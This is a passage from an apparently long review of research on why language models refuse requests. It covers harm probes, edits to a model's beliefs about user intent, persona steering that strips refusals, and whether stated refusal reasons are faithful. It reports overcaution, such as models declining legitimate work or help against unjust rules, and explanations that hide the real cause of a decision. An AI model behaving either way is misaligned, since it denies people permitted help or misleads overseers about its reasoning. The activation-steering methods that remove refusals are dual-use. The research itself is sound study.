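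The team also checked whether these directions merely reflected the subjects of the prompts. They had a language model rewrite the prompts behind a safety direction, keeping the subjects but asking for things a chatbot can't do. Then they computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and steered with it. Among 50 harmful requests, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26. For example, the model originally cited illegality when it refused a request about taxidermy on humans. After steering, it cited an AI's lack of personal experience and inability to act in the physical world. Four of the six kinds of rewriting shifted the stated reasons as expected, and the other two had no measurable effect.

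### Harmful content or harmful intent?

None of these studies shows that a model thinks the requester is malicious, because they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, not malicious requesters with innocent ones. Llorente-Saguer's title mentions "harmful intent", but the probes were trained on AdvBench, a list of direct instructions to do harmful things, and Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A request for bomb-making instructions differs from a request for the benefits of yoga in its subject, in the danger of the answer and in what it suggests about the person asking.

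To see why this matters, let $d$ be 1 if the content is dangerous and 0 if it isn't, and let $m$ be 1 if the requester seems malicious and 0 if not. Suppose a probe gives each prompt the score

$$s = a\,d + b\,m,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are how strongly it responds to danger and to malice. If the harmful prompts are all both dangerous and suspicious, they score $a+b$, and the harmless ones score 0. Any probe for which $a+b$ is positive then has a perfect AUROC. A probe that detects only danger ($a=1$, $b=0$) does exactly as well as one that detects only malice ($a=0$, $b=1$).

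A probe for harmful content and a probe for malicious intent would give different results for a vaccine researcher who asks how a pathogen spreads, since the content is dangerous but the researcher means no harm. They would also give different results for someone who plans to build a bomb and asks for the volume of a sphere. Datasets like AdvBench and Alpaca contain few such cases, so a high score on them can't show whether a probe detects malice or only harmful content.

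Other studies use similar data. The probes in *Latent Undertow* (2026) are meant to classify "user intent", but their classes are types of message. The benign class contains requests for things like coding, customer support and creative writing, and the malicious class contains attacks on the model, unsafe requests and scam messages. A security trainer's request for a sample scam would presumably count as malicious. *HARC* (2026) computes its harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, another collection of ordinary conversations.

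Some probes may detect superficial features of a prompt rather than danger. Every AdvBench prompt ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so Llorente-Saguer had to delete the final punctuation to keep a program using only punctuation from being able to score above 0.99. Vocabulary causes the same problem. In an exploratory forum post, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace report that harm probes scored about 0.9 on a model that had barely begun training and could hardly have understood anything. The score fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when they had the test prompts reworded. On the fully trained model, the score was high even with the new wording, so training seems to produce more than a list of alarming words.

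In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes adapted from Llorente-Saguer's on a harder comparison. Schwarz wrote that the right decision on a request depends on its text, intent and context, such as whether the person has authorisation. The main test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic and in similar form, one for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. For instance, someone might want to adapt a malicious program for an attack, or to analyse it while responding to one.

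Across five models, the probes' AUROC fell from above 0.99 on the usual data to between 0.70 and 0.86 on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. Schwarz had set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of ordinary harmful prompts, but the probes also flagged between 69% and 99% of the legitimate requests, including 69 of the 70 for Llama. The harmful request in a pair usually scored higher than the legitimate one, but both tended to score high. The probes therefore responded largely to a dangerous topic, even when the request was for legitimate work.

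The models' activations contained more information than these probes used. New probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. But this distinction was between requests for different actions, not between people. Schwarz says the study concerns the request as expressed rather than any hidden intent or real authorisation.

A harm probe can also pick up the refusal itself. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that a probe's readings mix the model's judgement of the request with its plan for the reply, and that detection scores can't be used to separate the two. A reading of harm might therefore come from a refusal the model has already begun to form, rather than from a judgement that led to the refusal.

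Reply inversion has a different limitation, because it only involves asking the model whether a prompt could cause harm. A model could answer "Certainly" about the vaccine researcher's question without doubting the researcher. Steering along the harmfulness direction therefore shows that judging a prompt harmful can lead to a refusal, as the risk reading predicts, but a model that takes dangerous content as a sign of a dangerous person would respond in the same way. Separating these explanations requires changing what the model believes about the user while keeping the request the same.

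## Do a model's beliefs about the requester's intent cause it to refuse?

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, to try to make it believe its users were well-meaning. The requests stayed the same, but its refusals of harmful ones fell from 98% to 62%. This is more direct evidence for the intent reading than any comparison of refusal rates, but the edit probably changed more than that one belief.

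### Reading a belief and writing it back

A model could refuse a locked-out tenant because it mistakenly believes the tenant is a burglar. Holmov and colleagues therefore labeled users by what the model believed about them, rather than by what they were really like. They gave the model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 traits such as gender, income, trust in AI and intent. The question about the user's underlying intent offered "good-faith" and "abusive" as answers. The team asked each question in several wordings, reordered the options, and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each answer. Answers about intent were the most stable, with 92% to 95% of the wordings producing the majority answer in each of the three models tested.

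The next step was to find these beliefs in the activations, using a method called Belief Self-Distillation. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and doesn't change the parameters of either.

1. The teacher reads the conversation. A matrix $A$, the read map, compresses its activations at the last token, $h_T$, into a user vector of 128 numbers, $v = A h_T$. For Llama, this is a reduction from 4,096 numbers.
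2. The student sees only a question about the user, without the conversation. A second matrix $B$, the write map, expands the user vector and adds it to the student's activations, which become $h_S + Bv$.
3. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the student's answers match those the model gave when it could read the conversation.

If a user mentioned being short of money and the student answers that the user's income is low, that information must have come through the 128 numbers, because the student has no other access to it. Holmov and colleagues trained the maps on about 50,000 conversations from a collection made up of slightly under half ordinary chats and the rest adversarial prompts.

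To edit the belief about intent, they averaged the user vectors from conversations in which the model took the user for adversarial, did the same for benign users, and subtracted:

$$\Delta v = \mu_{\text{benign}} - \mu_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

Adding $\alpha B\,\Delta v$ to the activations, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, should then make the model see the user as more benign. Across all the traits, these edits changed Llama's answer about the user in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for edits computed from the full activations and 13% for random edits. The method worked less well on the other two models, Qwen3-8B (51%) and OLMo-3-7B (44%).

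The team also compared traits that a model infers with traits that a user announces. They put statements like "I don't have much money" in front of ordinary tasks and trained probes to recover the trait. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.34, these probes scored 0.99 on announced traits in Llama, but only 0.43 on traits it had inferred from conversations. Probes trained on inferred traits scored about 0.7 on announced ones, so an announcement does have something in common with a belief. Still, adding "I'm authorised to do this" to a message may not do much to make a model believe it, which may partly explain why such statements didn't help the students in the cyber defence competition.

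### Refusals before and after the edit

Before editing anything, the team checked whether Llama's view of the user predicted its refusals. For each of 390 questions on forbidden topics, they measured the user's position on the line from adversarial to benign. This position alone predicted refusal with 88% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.94.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model infers intent partly from the request. Suppose 200 of the 390 questions are dangerous, and Llama refuses only those, because they are dangerous. Suppose it also judges the user to be malicious on 90% of the dangerous questions and 10% of the others. Its belief about the user would then match its decision on 351 of the 390 questions, or 90%, without influencing any of those decisions.

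The editing experiment avoids this problem by leaving the request as it was. It used harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT.

| Edit to Llama's activations | Refusal rate | Specificity of replies (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.86 |
| Intent, from adversarial to benign | 62% | 3.30 |
| Gender, from female to male | 87% | 2.06 |
| Random direction, average of three | 87% | 2.66 |

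Random edits of the same size also removed some refusals, so about 11 of the 36 points come from disturbing the model at all, and the remaining 25 depend on the direction of the edit. Changing the user's apparent gender removed no more refusals than a random edit did, so changing just any belief about the user isn't enough. The increase in specificity suggests that Llama was answering the requests rather than producing nonsense, which would also reduce refusals.

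### What else the edit may have changed

Conversations with apparently adversarial users also differ from benign ones in what the users asked for. Suppose nine in ten of the adversarial conversations contain a dangerous request, compared with one in ten of the benign ones. An edit that moves the model from the adversarial average to the benign average then also moves it from mostly dangerous requests to mostly safe ones, so it might make both the request and the user look safer to the model.

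The user vector could still contain information about how dangerous the request is. Compression should remove some of it, because training only optimizes the vector to reproduce beliefs about the user, but nothing in the training forces all of it out. The vector has 128 numbers, and 31 would be enough to record every belief, since the 13 traits have 44 possible values between them and the probabilities for each trait must add up to 1. The questions about intent are also imprecise. One version offered "adversarial" and "harmless" as the options, and a model could choose between those from the request alone, without forming a separate view of the person.

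In a version of the reply-inversion test, an experimenter could make the same edit and ask Llama whether each request might cause harm. If Llama still answered yes for requests for bomb instructions but refused them less often, the edit would have reduced refusals by some means other than making the requests seem less harmful. Holmov and colleagues don't report a test like this.

The edit also changes more than the model's view of the user's intent. In all three models, the direction from adversarial to benign intent was almost the same as the directions from distrust of AI to trust, from low to high tolerance of its errors, and from a hostile to a conversational manner. The average cosine similarity among the four was 0.91, so moving the model's representation of a user one unit along the intent direction also moves it about 0.9 units along the others. Llama may therefore have refused less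 because users seemed friendlier, rather than because they seemed more innocent.

In Llama, editing one trait also changed the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. The gender control is somewhat reassuring, because editing gender presumably changed other beliefs too, yet it affected refusals no more than a random edit did. But the control can't separate the effect of intent from that of the three traits that lie on the same line.

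### A direct push on refusal

An edit can also reduce refusals without acting through a belief, if its direction happens to overlap with the model's refusal direction. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this in six models by steering them towards traits with no obvious link to refusal. Steering towards self-awareness generally made the models comply with more harmful requests, while steering towards coordination with other AIs made them comply with fewer. When the prompts included a simple attempt to get around the safety training, overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects in five of the six models.

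Although overlap predicted the effects, Li and colleagues found that removing the overlapping part of each direction before steering reduced the effects in those five models by only about 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

Random edits can't rule out this kind of direct push, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions almost certainly overlaps very little with the refusal direction. The gender direction may also overlap little with it. A better control would be a direction that overlaps with the refusal direction as much as the intent direction does but is unrelated to the user. Holmov and colleagues could also remove any overlap with the refusal direction from the intent edit and measure how much of the 25-point effect remains. They don't report measuring the overlap.

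Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, ran a comparable check on a different belief, the model's belief that it is being tested. Reasoning models sometimes write that they are probably being tested, and they tend to refuse more when they do. The team identified neurons (single numbers inside the MLP components) in QwQ-32B whose values changed when the model wrote this, and held 5,000 of them at their usual values. The model mentioned tests much less and refused less. When the team repeated the intervention but left the neurons' contribution along the refusal direction unchanged, mentions of tests stayed rare and about half of the lost refusals came back.

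So about half of the drop came from a direct effect on refusal. If the same were true of intent, the 25 points would shrink to 12 or 13, but this is only a guess based on a different belief in a different model.

It is also debatable whether a direct effect should count against the belief. If the neurons that register a test also push the model towards refusing, that push may be how the belief causes refusal. Feng and colleagues point out that their neurons' contribution to refusal is fixed in the model's weights. But researchers construct a steering direction from examples, and it might overlap with refusal only because of the examples they chose. Attributing the 25 points to a belief about intent therefore requires showing that the overlap exists when Llama processes requests normally.

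The refusal experiments cover only Llama, but the three models represent users in similar ways. When the team converted user vectors from one model's format to another's, the second model adopted the first one's belief 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random conversion. Other models may therefore represent malicious intent much as Llama does, but they may not use that representation in the same way when deciding whether to refuse. Zhong and colleagues found that in the much larger Claude Sonnet 5, the user's identity affected suspicion more than outright refusals.

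### The refusals that remained

Llama still refused 62% of the requests after the edit. The edit may not have removed Llama's suspicion of the requester, so we can't infer from this figure how many refusals depend on risk or complicity. Holmov and colleagues conclude only that the model takes both the request and the requester into account, but even that is hard to infer from the 62% for the same reason.

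Edits to the eight traits that the team considers relevant to safety changed Llama's answer about the user in an average of 83% of tests. If the intent edit failed as often on the harmful requests, Llama would still have taken the user for malicious in 17% of cases. The failure rate could be higher, since a request for help with something like identity theft itself suggests malice. The edit also acts at a single layer, and later layers can still use the words of the request to represent the user as malicious again.

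Changing the model's answer from "adversarial" to "benign" may not be enough either, because the model could still refuse based on its belief about intent. The answer changes once the estimated probability of malice falls below one half, but the threshold for refusing a very harmful request may be far lower. Suppose an edit reduces the model's estimate from 90% to 1%, and the threshold is 0.01%. The model now thinks the user is almost certainly harmless, but it still refuses because its estimate is a hundred times the threshold.

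Even if the edit removed all suspicion, suspected intent might have been one of two sufficient reasons for the original refusals. A locksmith might turn away anyone he distrusts and also never explain how to open bank vaults. If a caller he distrusts asks about a vault and then proves his honesty, the locksmith still won't answer, but his distrust could have made him refuse a different request. Likewise, the refusals that remain after the edit could show that danger was a sufficient reason without showing that suspicion had no effect.

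To measure how much danger contributes, researchers would have to edit the model's belief about danger too. They could compare four versions of each request: one with the original beliefs, one with the intent made to look benign, one with the content made to look safe, and one with both changes. If making the content look safe removed most of the 62%, danger would be the likely cause. If it made little difference, the researchers would have to look for leftover suspicion or another reason, such as complicity.

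The published refusal experiment edits perceived intent only from adversarial to benign, on harmful requests. Researchers could also try the reverse edit on harmless requests. If a model refuses because it thinks the requester is malicious, then making it suspect someone who asks for a pancake recipe should produce at least some refusals.

### Earlier and later work on user personas

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) linked refusals to a model's view of its user. They tested Llama 2 13B on 100 harmful queries that another model had reworded to sound less obviously harmful, and Llama answered 39% of them. They then gave the user either a good trait, such as being altruistic or law-abiding, or its opposite.

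When Ghandeharioun and colleagues had the user describe their own character in the prompt, most of the bad traits made Llama answer less, but curiosity was the only good trait that clearly made it answer more. The researchers suspected that the model distrusts people who claim to be good. Good impressions had more effect when they steered the model's activations instead. Subtracting the direction for a selfish user raised the share of answered queries to about 52%.

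To see how the model interpreted a query, the researchers copied activations from the query into a new prompt to get an explanation of why the user had made the request. Subtracting selfishness made the model's explanations more charitable. In these explanations, someone who asked how to make a loud noise with household items wanted a relaxing do-it-yourself project, and someone who asked for misinformation about a current event wanted a fictional study that would make readers think critically.

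The model seems to have understood the same query differently, as may also have happened in the experiments with memories. A model could refuse purely because a request looks dangerous, while its view of the person affects how dangerous the request looks. The refusal would then depend on a belief about the requester, as the intent reading holds, but the model's motive would be the danger of the request, as the risk reading holds. This possibility also makes the reply-inversion check on Holmov and colleagues' edit harder to interpret. If the edited model judged a request harmless, the edit might have changed its view of the content directly, or it might have changed its view of the person first.

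The 2024 study had the same problem with overlap, since its direction for a selfish user had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the refusal direction. Despite this similarity, subtracting the refusal direction raised the share of answered queries only from 39% to 42%, a much smaller effect than subtracting the selfish-user direction did. Some of the similarity may have come from the method, because the team built both directions from yes-or-no questions, and directions built towards the answer "Yes" tended to resemble each other regardless of what they meant.

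Selfishness is also very different from malice, and most of the results came from one model. The study supports only a general link between refusals and a favourable or unfavourable view of the user.

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) divides a model's representation of the user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that each occupies its own small group of directions, called a subspace, rather than all sharing one generic user direction. A user's position within these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse a particular prompt, and interventions within them change the model's inferred profile of the user. Changing that profile doesn't by itself show that refusal changes, so these findings are better evidence of how a model represents intent than of whether its beliefs about intent cause refusal.

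The finding seems to conflict with Holmov and colleagues' result that intent, hostility and two attitudes to AI lie on a single line. Both could be right, since a model might separate a user's intent from their expertise or mood but not from their manner. The single line may also partly reflect the training conversations. More than half were adversarial prompts, and if the people in them seemed malicious, hostile and distrustful together, averaging over conversations would not easily separate those traits. Conversations with rude but honest users and polite but dishonest ones would show whether models can distinguish intent from manner.

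### The assistant's own persona

Changing a model's persona can also change whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two small models towards a "compliant" persona. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Holmov and colleagues used in their refusal tests, went from refusing 97.4% of 313 harmful requests to refusing 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 69% to 32%.

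These figures overstate how compliant Llama became. Only 42% of its replies counted as harmful compliance. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and Zhong and Li describe these as typically incoherent or off-topic.

The persona seems to act late, after the model has begun to form a refusal. Adding the refusal direction back at an early layer left Llama's refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at two later layers raised the rate to 65.5%. Removing the persona direction at the layer where it had been added restored refusals to 96.8%, as expected, since the removal mostly undoes the addition. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, which is more informative because removing a random direction there restored none. A model may therefore suspect a user, or recognise a request as dangerous, and still answer because of the character it has adopted.

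This matters for the complicity reading, under which a refusal depends partly on the refuser's own scruples. The decision rule represents those scruples with $K$, the weight the refuser gives to having taken part in harm, while $p$ describes the requester. A persona with a lower $K$ would refuse less often even if its view of the requester stayed the same.

But other changes to the refuser would have the same effect, and Zhong and Li's persona is closer to one of these. The instructions behind it contrast a helper who shares information fully with one who withholds it. One positive instruction reads "Withholding factual information is a disservice", which amounts to raising $B$, the value of helping. With $B=H=K=1$ and $A=0$, the refusal threshold is one third. Raising $B$ to 10 moves it to five sixths, although the refuser minds complicity as much as before. None of the instructions mentions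 guilt or taking part in a wrong. Several negative instructions tell the model to refuse, and one tells it to respond with suspicion, so the direction may also contain some refusal and distrust of the user.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied the assistant's character more broadly, in three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. It compared the models' activations in their default role with those when playing up to 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts, and called the difference the "Assistant Axis". When prompts assigned the models a harmful character, steering their activations towards the default Assistant greatly reduced harmful replies but increased refusals only slightly, and only in some models.

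Most of the time, the models answered a safer version of the question. In one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B had to play an eco-extremist and say how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. When steered towards the Assistant, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Such replies withhold part of the requested answer, so they are partial refusals in the sense used here, although Lu and colleagues don't count them as refusals. They could come from concern about the harm a full answer might do or from unwillingness to help cause it.

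To test the complicity reading, researchers would need to build personas for the purpose. They could compare a helper who objects to contributing to a wrong with one who cares only about whether harm results, and make both equally keen to share information. They could then ask each persona a question whose answer makes no difference to whether harm results, such as the volume of a sphere, once as someone who says they are building a bomb and once as a student doing homework. If the complicity reading is right, the first persona should refuse the bomb-maker more often than the second does, and both should help the student.

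## Do the reasons a model gives for refusing show why it refused?

Most refusals come with a reason, and reading it is much easier than editing a model's activations. If a model declines to explain how a lock works and says the advice could help burglars, the person asking might conclude that it was worried about the content and didn't suspect them. That conclusion is safe only if the stated reason caused the refusal. Developers train models to refuse and to write acceptable explanations, and a model could learn to do both without learning to report why it refused.

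### The reasons models give

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* sorts the reasons given in 2,461 refusals into four categories. The researchers sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two models. The table shows the categories and what each reason would suggest if it were accurate.

| Stated reason | Share of refusals | Typical wording | Reading it would support |
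|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 70.2% | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical" | Risk, complicity or intent, depending on the details |
| None | 23.0% | "I can't help with that" | None |
| Policy | 6.0% | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that" | None, unless the model describes the rule |
| Capacity | 0.8% | "I do not have sufficient information" | None, since inability isn't a refusal in the sense used here |

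The ethics category combines reasons that the three readings keep apart. A model might decline the lock question because the answer could help burglars, because it won't help anyone break in, or because the user seems to be planning a burglary, and all three reasons would count as ethics. One of the researchers' coding examples is a refusal that combines risk and complicity, calling it "not safe or ethical to encourage or assist someone" in harming themselves. So the 70% can't be divided among the readings.

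The researchers separately recorded whether a refusal presented the request, or the intent behind it, as wrong. Most models' refusals did so 55% to 91% of the time, compared with 4% to 11% for GPT-4o and two Llama models. These figures don't show how often models accuse users of meaning harm, because they also include refusals that condemn only the request. A few refusals come close to an accusation. For example, when a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined and recommended professional help if the user was having thoughts about harming others.

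When a model cites policy, its reason for refusing is hard to interpret because the policy might concern either danger or intent. OpenAI's Model Spec has rules of both kinds. Claims of inability can also mislead, since people often say "I can't" to decline something they can do. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that knowledge-based and safety-based refusals share a dominant direction in the model's activations, so they may be less distinct inside the model than their wording suggests.

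Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies, 77 of which were refusals, and agreed on the reason every time (Cohen's kappa of 1). GPT-5.5 then labelled all 3,200 replies, and its reason matched the human label in 72 of the 77 refusals. If a refusal gave several reasons, the coders chose the one closest to the words that declined the request, so the percentages leave out some of the reasons models gave. A safety classifier had marked the requests as unsafe, and models may give different reasons when they refuse borderline requests, where users have more cause to wonder whether the model suspects them.

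### Different reasons for the same decision

A model's explanations can change a lot while its decisions hardly change. Qwen3-32B gave no reason in 9% of its refusals with reasoning on, compared with 18% with reasoning off, and it gave ethical reasons more often. Yet it refused almost the same number of requests, 123 with reasoning and 126 without. The difference was larger between generations of OpenAI models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and GPT-5.3 in 9%, although both refused most of the requests.

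Style instructions could explain some of this. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes an OpenAI instruction to keep most refusals to one sentence, with a brief apology and statement of inability. Refusals should also "never be preachy". A model that followed this instruction would leave out its reason whether it refused because it suspected the user or because of the content, so a bare refusal from it would not be evidence for either.

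Researchers can also change the stated reason directly. Joad and colleagues steered a model in a way that made it more likely to cite its own limitations when refusing harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues' steered model mentioned the dangers of yoga when it refused, but those dangers may likewise have played no part in the refusal.

Models may also discuss a consideration at length without acting on it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested 18 versions of various models on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, such as a housing policy that discriminates by family status. The models declined 75.4% of these requests, counting replies that offered sympathy or other suggestions but no help evading the rule. They still declined 59.6% of the requests that needed no dangerous knowledge.

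In 56.5% of the refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed. That figure is probably too high, because the automated judge used to measure it found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. If a model agrees that a landlord is treating a tenant unfairly and still declines to help, it is hard to read the refusal as an accusation of malice.

Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are decoupled from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate. This seems too strong, because the merits of the rule made some difference. The models helped with 24.6% of requests to evade indefensible rules but only 4.2% of requests to evade fair ones. Also, a response counted as discussing a rule's legitimacy even if the model concluded that the rule was justified.

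### Predicting a refusal

If models know why they refuse, we might expect them to be able to predict when they will refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested this with 300 requests and two paraphrases of each. The requests covered ten sensitive topics and five levels of harm, from safe educational questions to plainly harmful requests. The model read a request, predicted whether it would refuse, and rated its confidence and how harmful the request was. It then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction, and responded. Partial refusals counted as refusals.

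The table shows how often the predictions were right, depending on how often the model actually refused different wordings of the request.

| How often the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
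| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Llama did badly overall mainly because it predicted refusals for many requests it then answered. All four models did worse on requests they treated inconsistently, but inconsistency alone could lower their accuracy, even if their self-knowledge were no worse on those requests. If a model refuses a request 30% of the time, always predicting that it will answer is right only 70% of the time.

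Prediction errors were most common at the fourth level of harm, which Gondil calls "likely harmful", not the third, "borderline" level. Claude Sonnet 4 made wrong predictions for 20.7% of fourth-level requests and 9.0% of third-level ones. Models refused 57% of fourth-level requests but only 0.3% of third-level ones, so the outcome was much less certain at the fourth level. Sonnet 4 mostly erred by predicting refusals that didn't happen. GPT-5.2 erred in both directions, and made 80% of its errors at maximum confidence.

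These scores are high, but a model could get them without special knowledge of itself. Of the 300 base requests, 200 were at the three lowest harm levels, 50 at the fourth and 50 at the fifth. If a model answered everything at the three lowest levels, refused 57% at the fourth and refused everything at the fifth, someone who knew only the harm levels could predict refusals for the top two and be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 was. To show that a model has such knowledge, an experimenter would need to show that it predicts its own refusals better than another model does with the same information.

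Even if a model predicted its refusals perfectly, the predictions wouldn't show why it refused. Suppose two models refuse the same 40 of 100 requests, one because it suspects the people asking and the other because the answers would be dangerous. Both could predict all 40 refusals. Gondil asked the models only whether they would refuse, so the study doesn't test whether they know why. It would be better to ask each model whether it would still refuse if the person asking were an apprentice locksmith, because the two models should give different answers.

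### Testing an explanation

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) put a description of the user before each request, such as a certified sex-education teacher or an assistant in a children's homework programme. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B how its answer would change without the description, then removed it to check. Before any special training, and with only a few worked examples, Qwen was right between 14% and 18% of the time on this task and two others.

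This is a poor result, but it may not measure self-knowledge, because Qwen may have misunderstood the question. On the refusal task, the model had to say whether its response would change and whether it would end up refusing or complying. Random guessing among the four possible answers would be right about 25% of the time.

The researchers then trained Qwen on correct explanations of its original behaviour. They tried to keep that behaviour the same, but it changed slightly. In refusal cases where this changed the correct explanation, the trained model described its current behaviour 63% of the time, even though every explanation in its training described the original. Training can therefore make a model's explanations depend on what it does.

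The researchers also tested how answers and explanations are linked inside the model, using multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. They copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Before training, the two effects had a correlation of only 0.20, so the answer and the explanation had largely different causes. After training, the correlation was 0.89. The researchers didn't run this test on refusals, but if refusals work the same way, a model without this training may explain a refusal through a process largely separate from the one that produced it.

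Another way to test a stated reason is to remove the problem it mentions. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with factual questions. A model chose among several options with short profiles and named a fact missing from a rejected option's profile. Rastogi then added either that fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the profile, and asked again.

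Rastogi found that adding the missing fact made models switch to the rejected option more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did in one group of three small models (odds ratio 3.57), but found no clear effect in a second group of three. In a version with more options, an irrelevant sentence also had more effect on the option the model had named than on one it hadn't mentioned, so adding any text to the named option could influence the choice.

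The same method would work for refusals. Suppose a model declines to explain how to open the lock on a house, and the reason it gives is that it can't tell whether the user lives there. An experimenter could add proof of address to one copy of the request and an unrelated document of the same length to another. If the model helped only when given the proof of address, the stated reason was probably part of why it refused.

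Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that a model's explanations are often informative but can leave out something important. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations help other models predict what it will do. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and 15% from small ones, misled every model that used them. The explanations helped least on a set of moral dilemmas.

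Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, changed details in questions to see which details affected a model's answers, then compared those with the details the model's explanations implied were important. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias. In the same way, a model might refuse partly because of who was asking and mention only the content. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly and must use indirect measures, which can disagree across tasks and models. The 7% figure therefore can't be applied to refusals.

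### Reasoning written before the answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the reasoning could be part of what causes a refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested this in four open models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. Answers that followed the same reasoning were much more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

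But the reasoning can affect the decision without including the reason for it. The researchers gave a small DeepSeek model a request to teach someone how to commit identity theft with stolen credit cards, and made the model begin its reasoning with one of five sentences. They generated 15 continuations from each sentence and scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

| How the opening sentence describes the task | Average score |
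|---|---|
| Someone is asking the model how to do it | 0.00 |
| Someone has asked a "really concerning question" about how to do it | 0.07 |
| The model is working out how to teach someone to do it | 0.18 |
| The model is working out how someone could do it with a stolen card | 0.87 |
| The model is working out how someone might do it with stolen cards | 0.98 |

The model refused when the sentence mentioned a person asking, and usually complied when the sentence treated the crime as a puzzle to work out. This doesn't necessarily show that refusals depend on the model's view of the requester, because none of the sentences mentions the requester's motives, and the model also mostly refused after the third sentence, which doesn't mention anyone asking.

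The openings had broadly similar effects on another small model trained on the same larger model's output. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models may have learned to associate certain phrases with refusals. The wording of the reasoning would then cause the refusal without reliably explaining it. This is one example from a set of prompts chosen because the outcome depended on the reasoning, so it may be unusual.

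Training can also affect which reasons appear. When asked for help setting up a fentanyl laboratory, GPT-OSS-20B reasoned that the request was disallowed content and cited a policy on illicit behaviour. A training method called deliberative alignment had taught the model to consult such policies. Its reasoning may therefore show that it applied the policy, but the fact that it didn't mention the user's motives is only weak evidence that it had no view of them.

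### How people hear refusals

People may hear an accusation in a refusal that doesn't contain one. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used language models for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. One user was telling a model that alcohol tired him more as he got older. The model replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt it was no longer on his side and worried about what would happen to the information he had shared.

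On its face, the reply was about the limits of medical advice. Another user asked about ritual uses of a prayer, and the model told her it couldn't break curses. She found this insulting because she hadn't asked it to. The model probably misjudged what she wanted, but misunderstanding a request is different from thinking the person means harm.

A third user described refusals as "shaming and blaming". She preferred the wording of the companion app Replika, which includes an apology and an explanation that the app is still learning how to talk about the topic. Tang and colleagues found that users often cared less about the literal wording than about whether it implied they were at fault. One professional thought a depressed person might hear a refusal as proof that even the AI didn't want to help, which is a feeling of being rejected rather than suspected.

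These accounts are good evidence of how refusals can feel, but the sample was small and the researchers had only the users' descriptions of what happened. Some users also thought the refusals came from a separate safety system. If they were right, the refusals may not have resulted from any view of the users formed by the model they were talking to.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* suggests why refusals can feel like blame. A claim of inability puts the responsibility on the model, citing a policy puts it on the developer, and an ethical objection puts it on the person who asked. Even in refusals about suicide and self-harm, models presented the request or intent as wrong around 40% of the time. However, the study analysed only the text of the refusals, not how users felt about them.

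In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more controlled study with 480 people, who each rated eight replies. Participants saw harmless-looking questions and imagined having a particular motive for asking, such as wanting classic jokes for a light-hearted book or wanting them to offend people. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full help, with explained refusals, redirection and general information in between.

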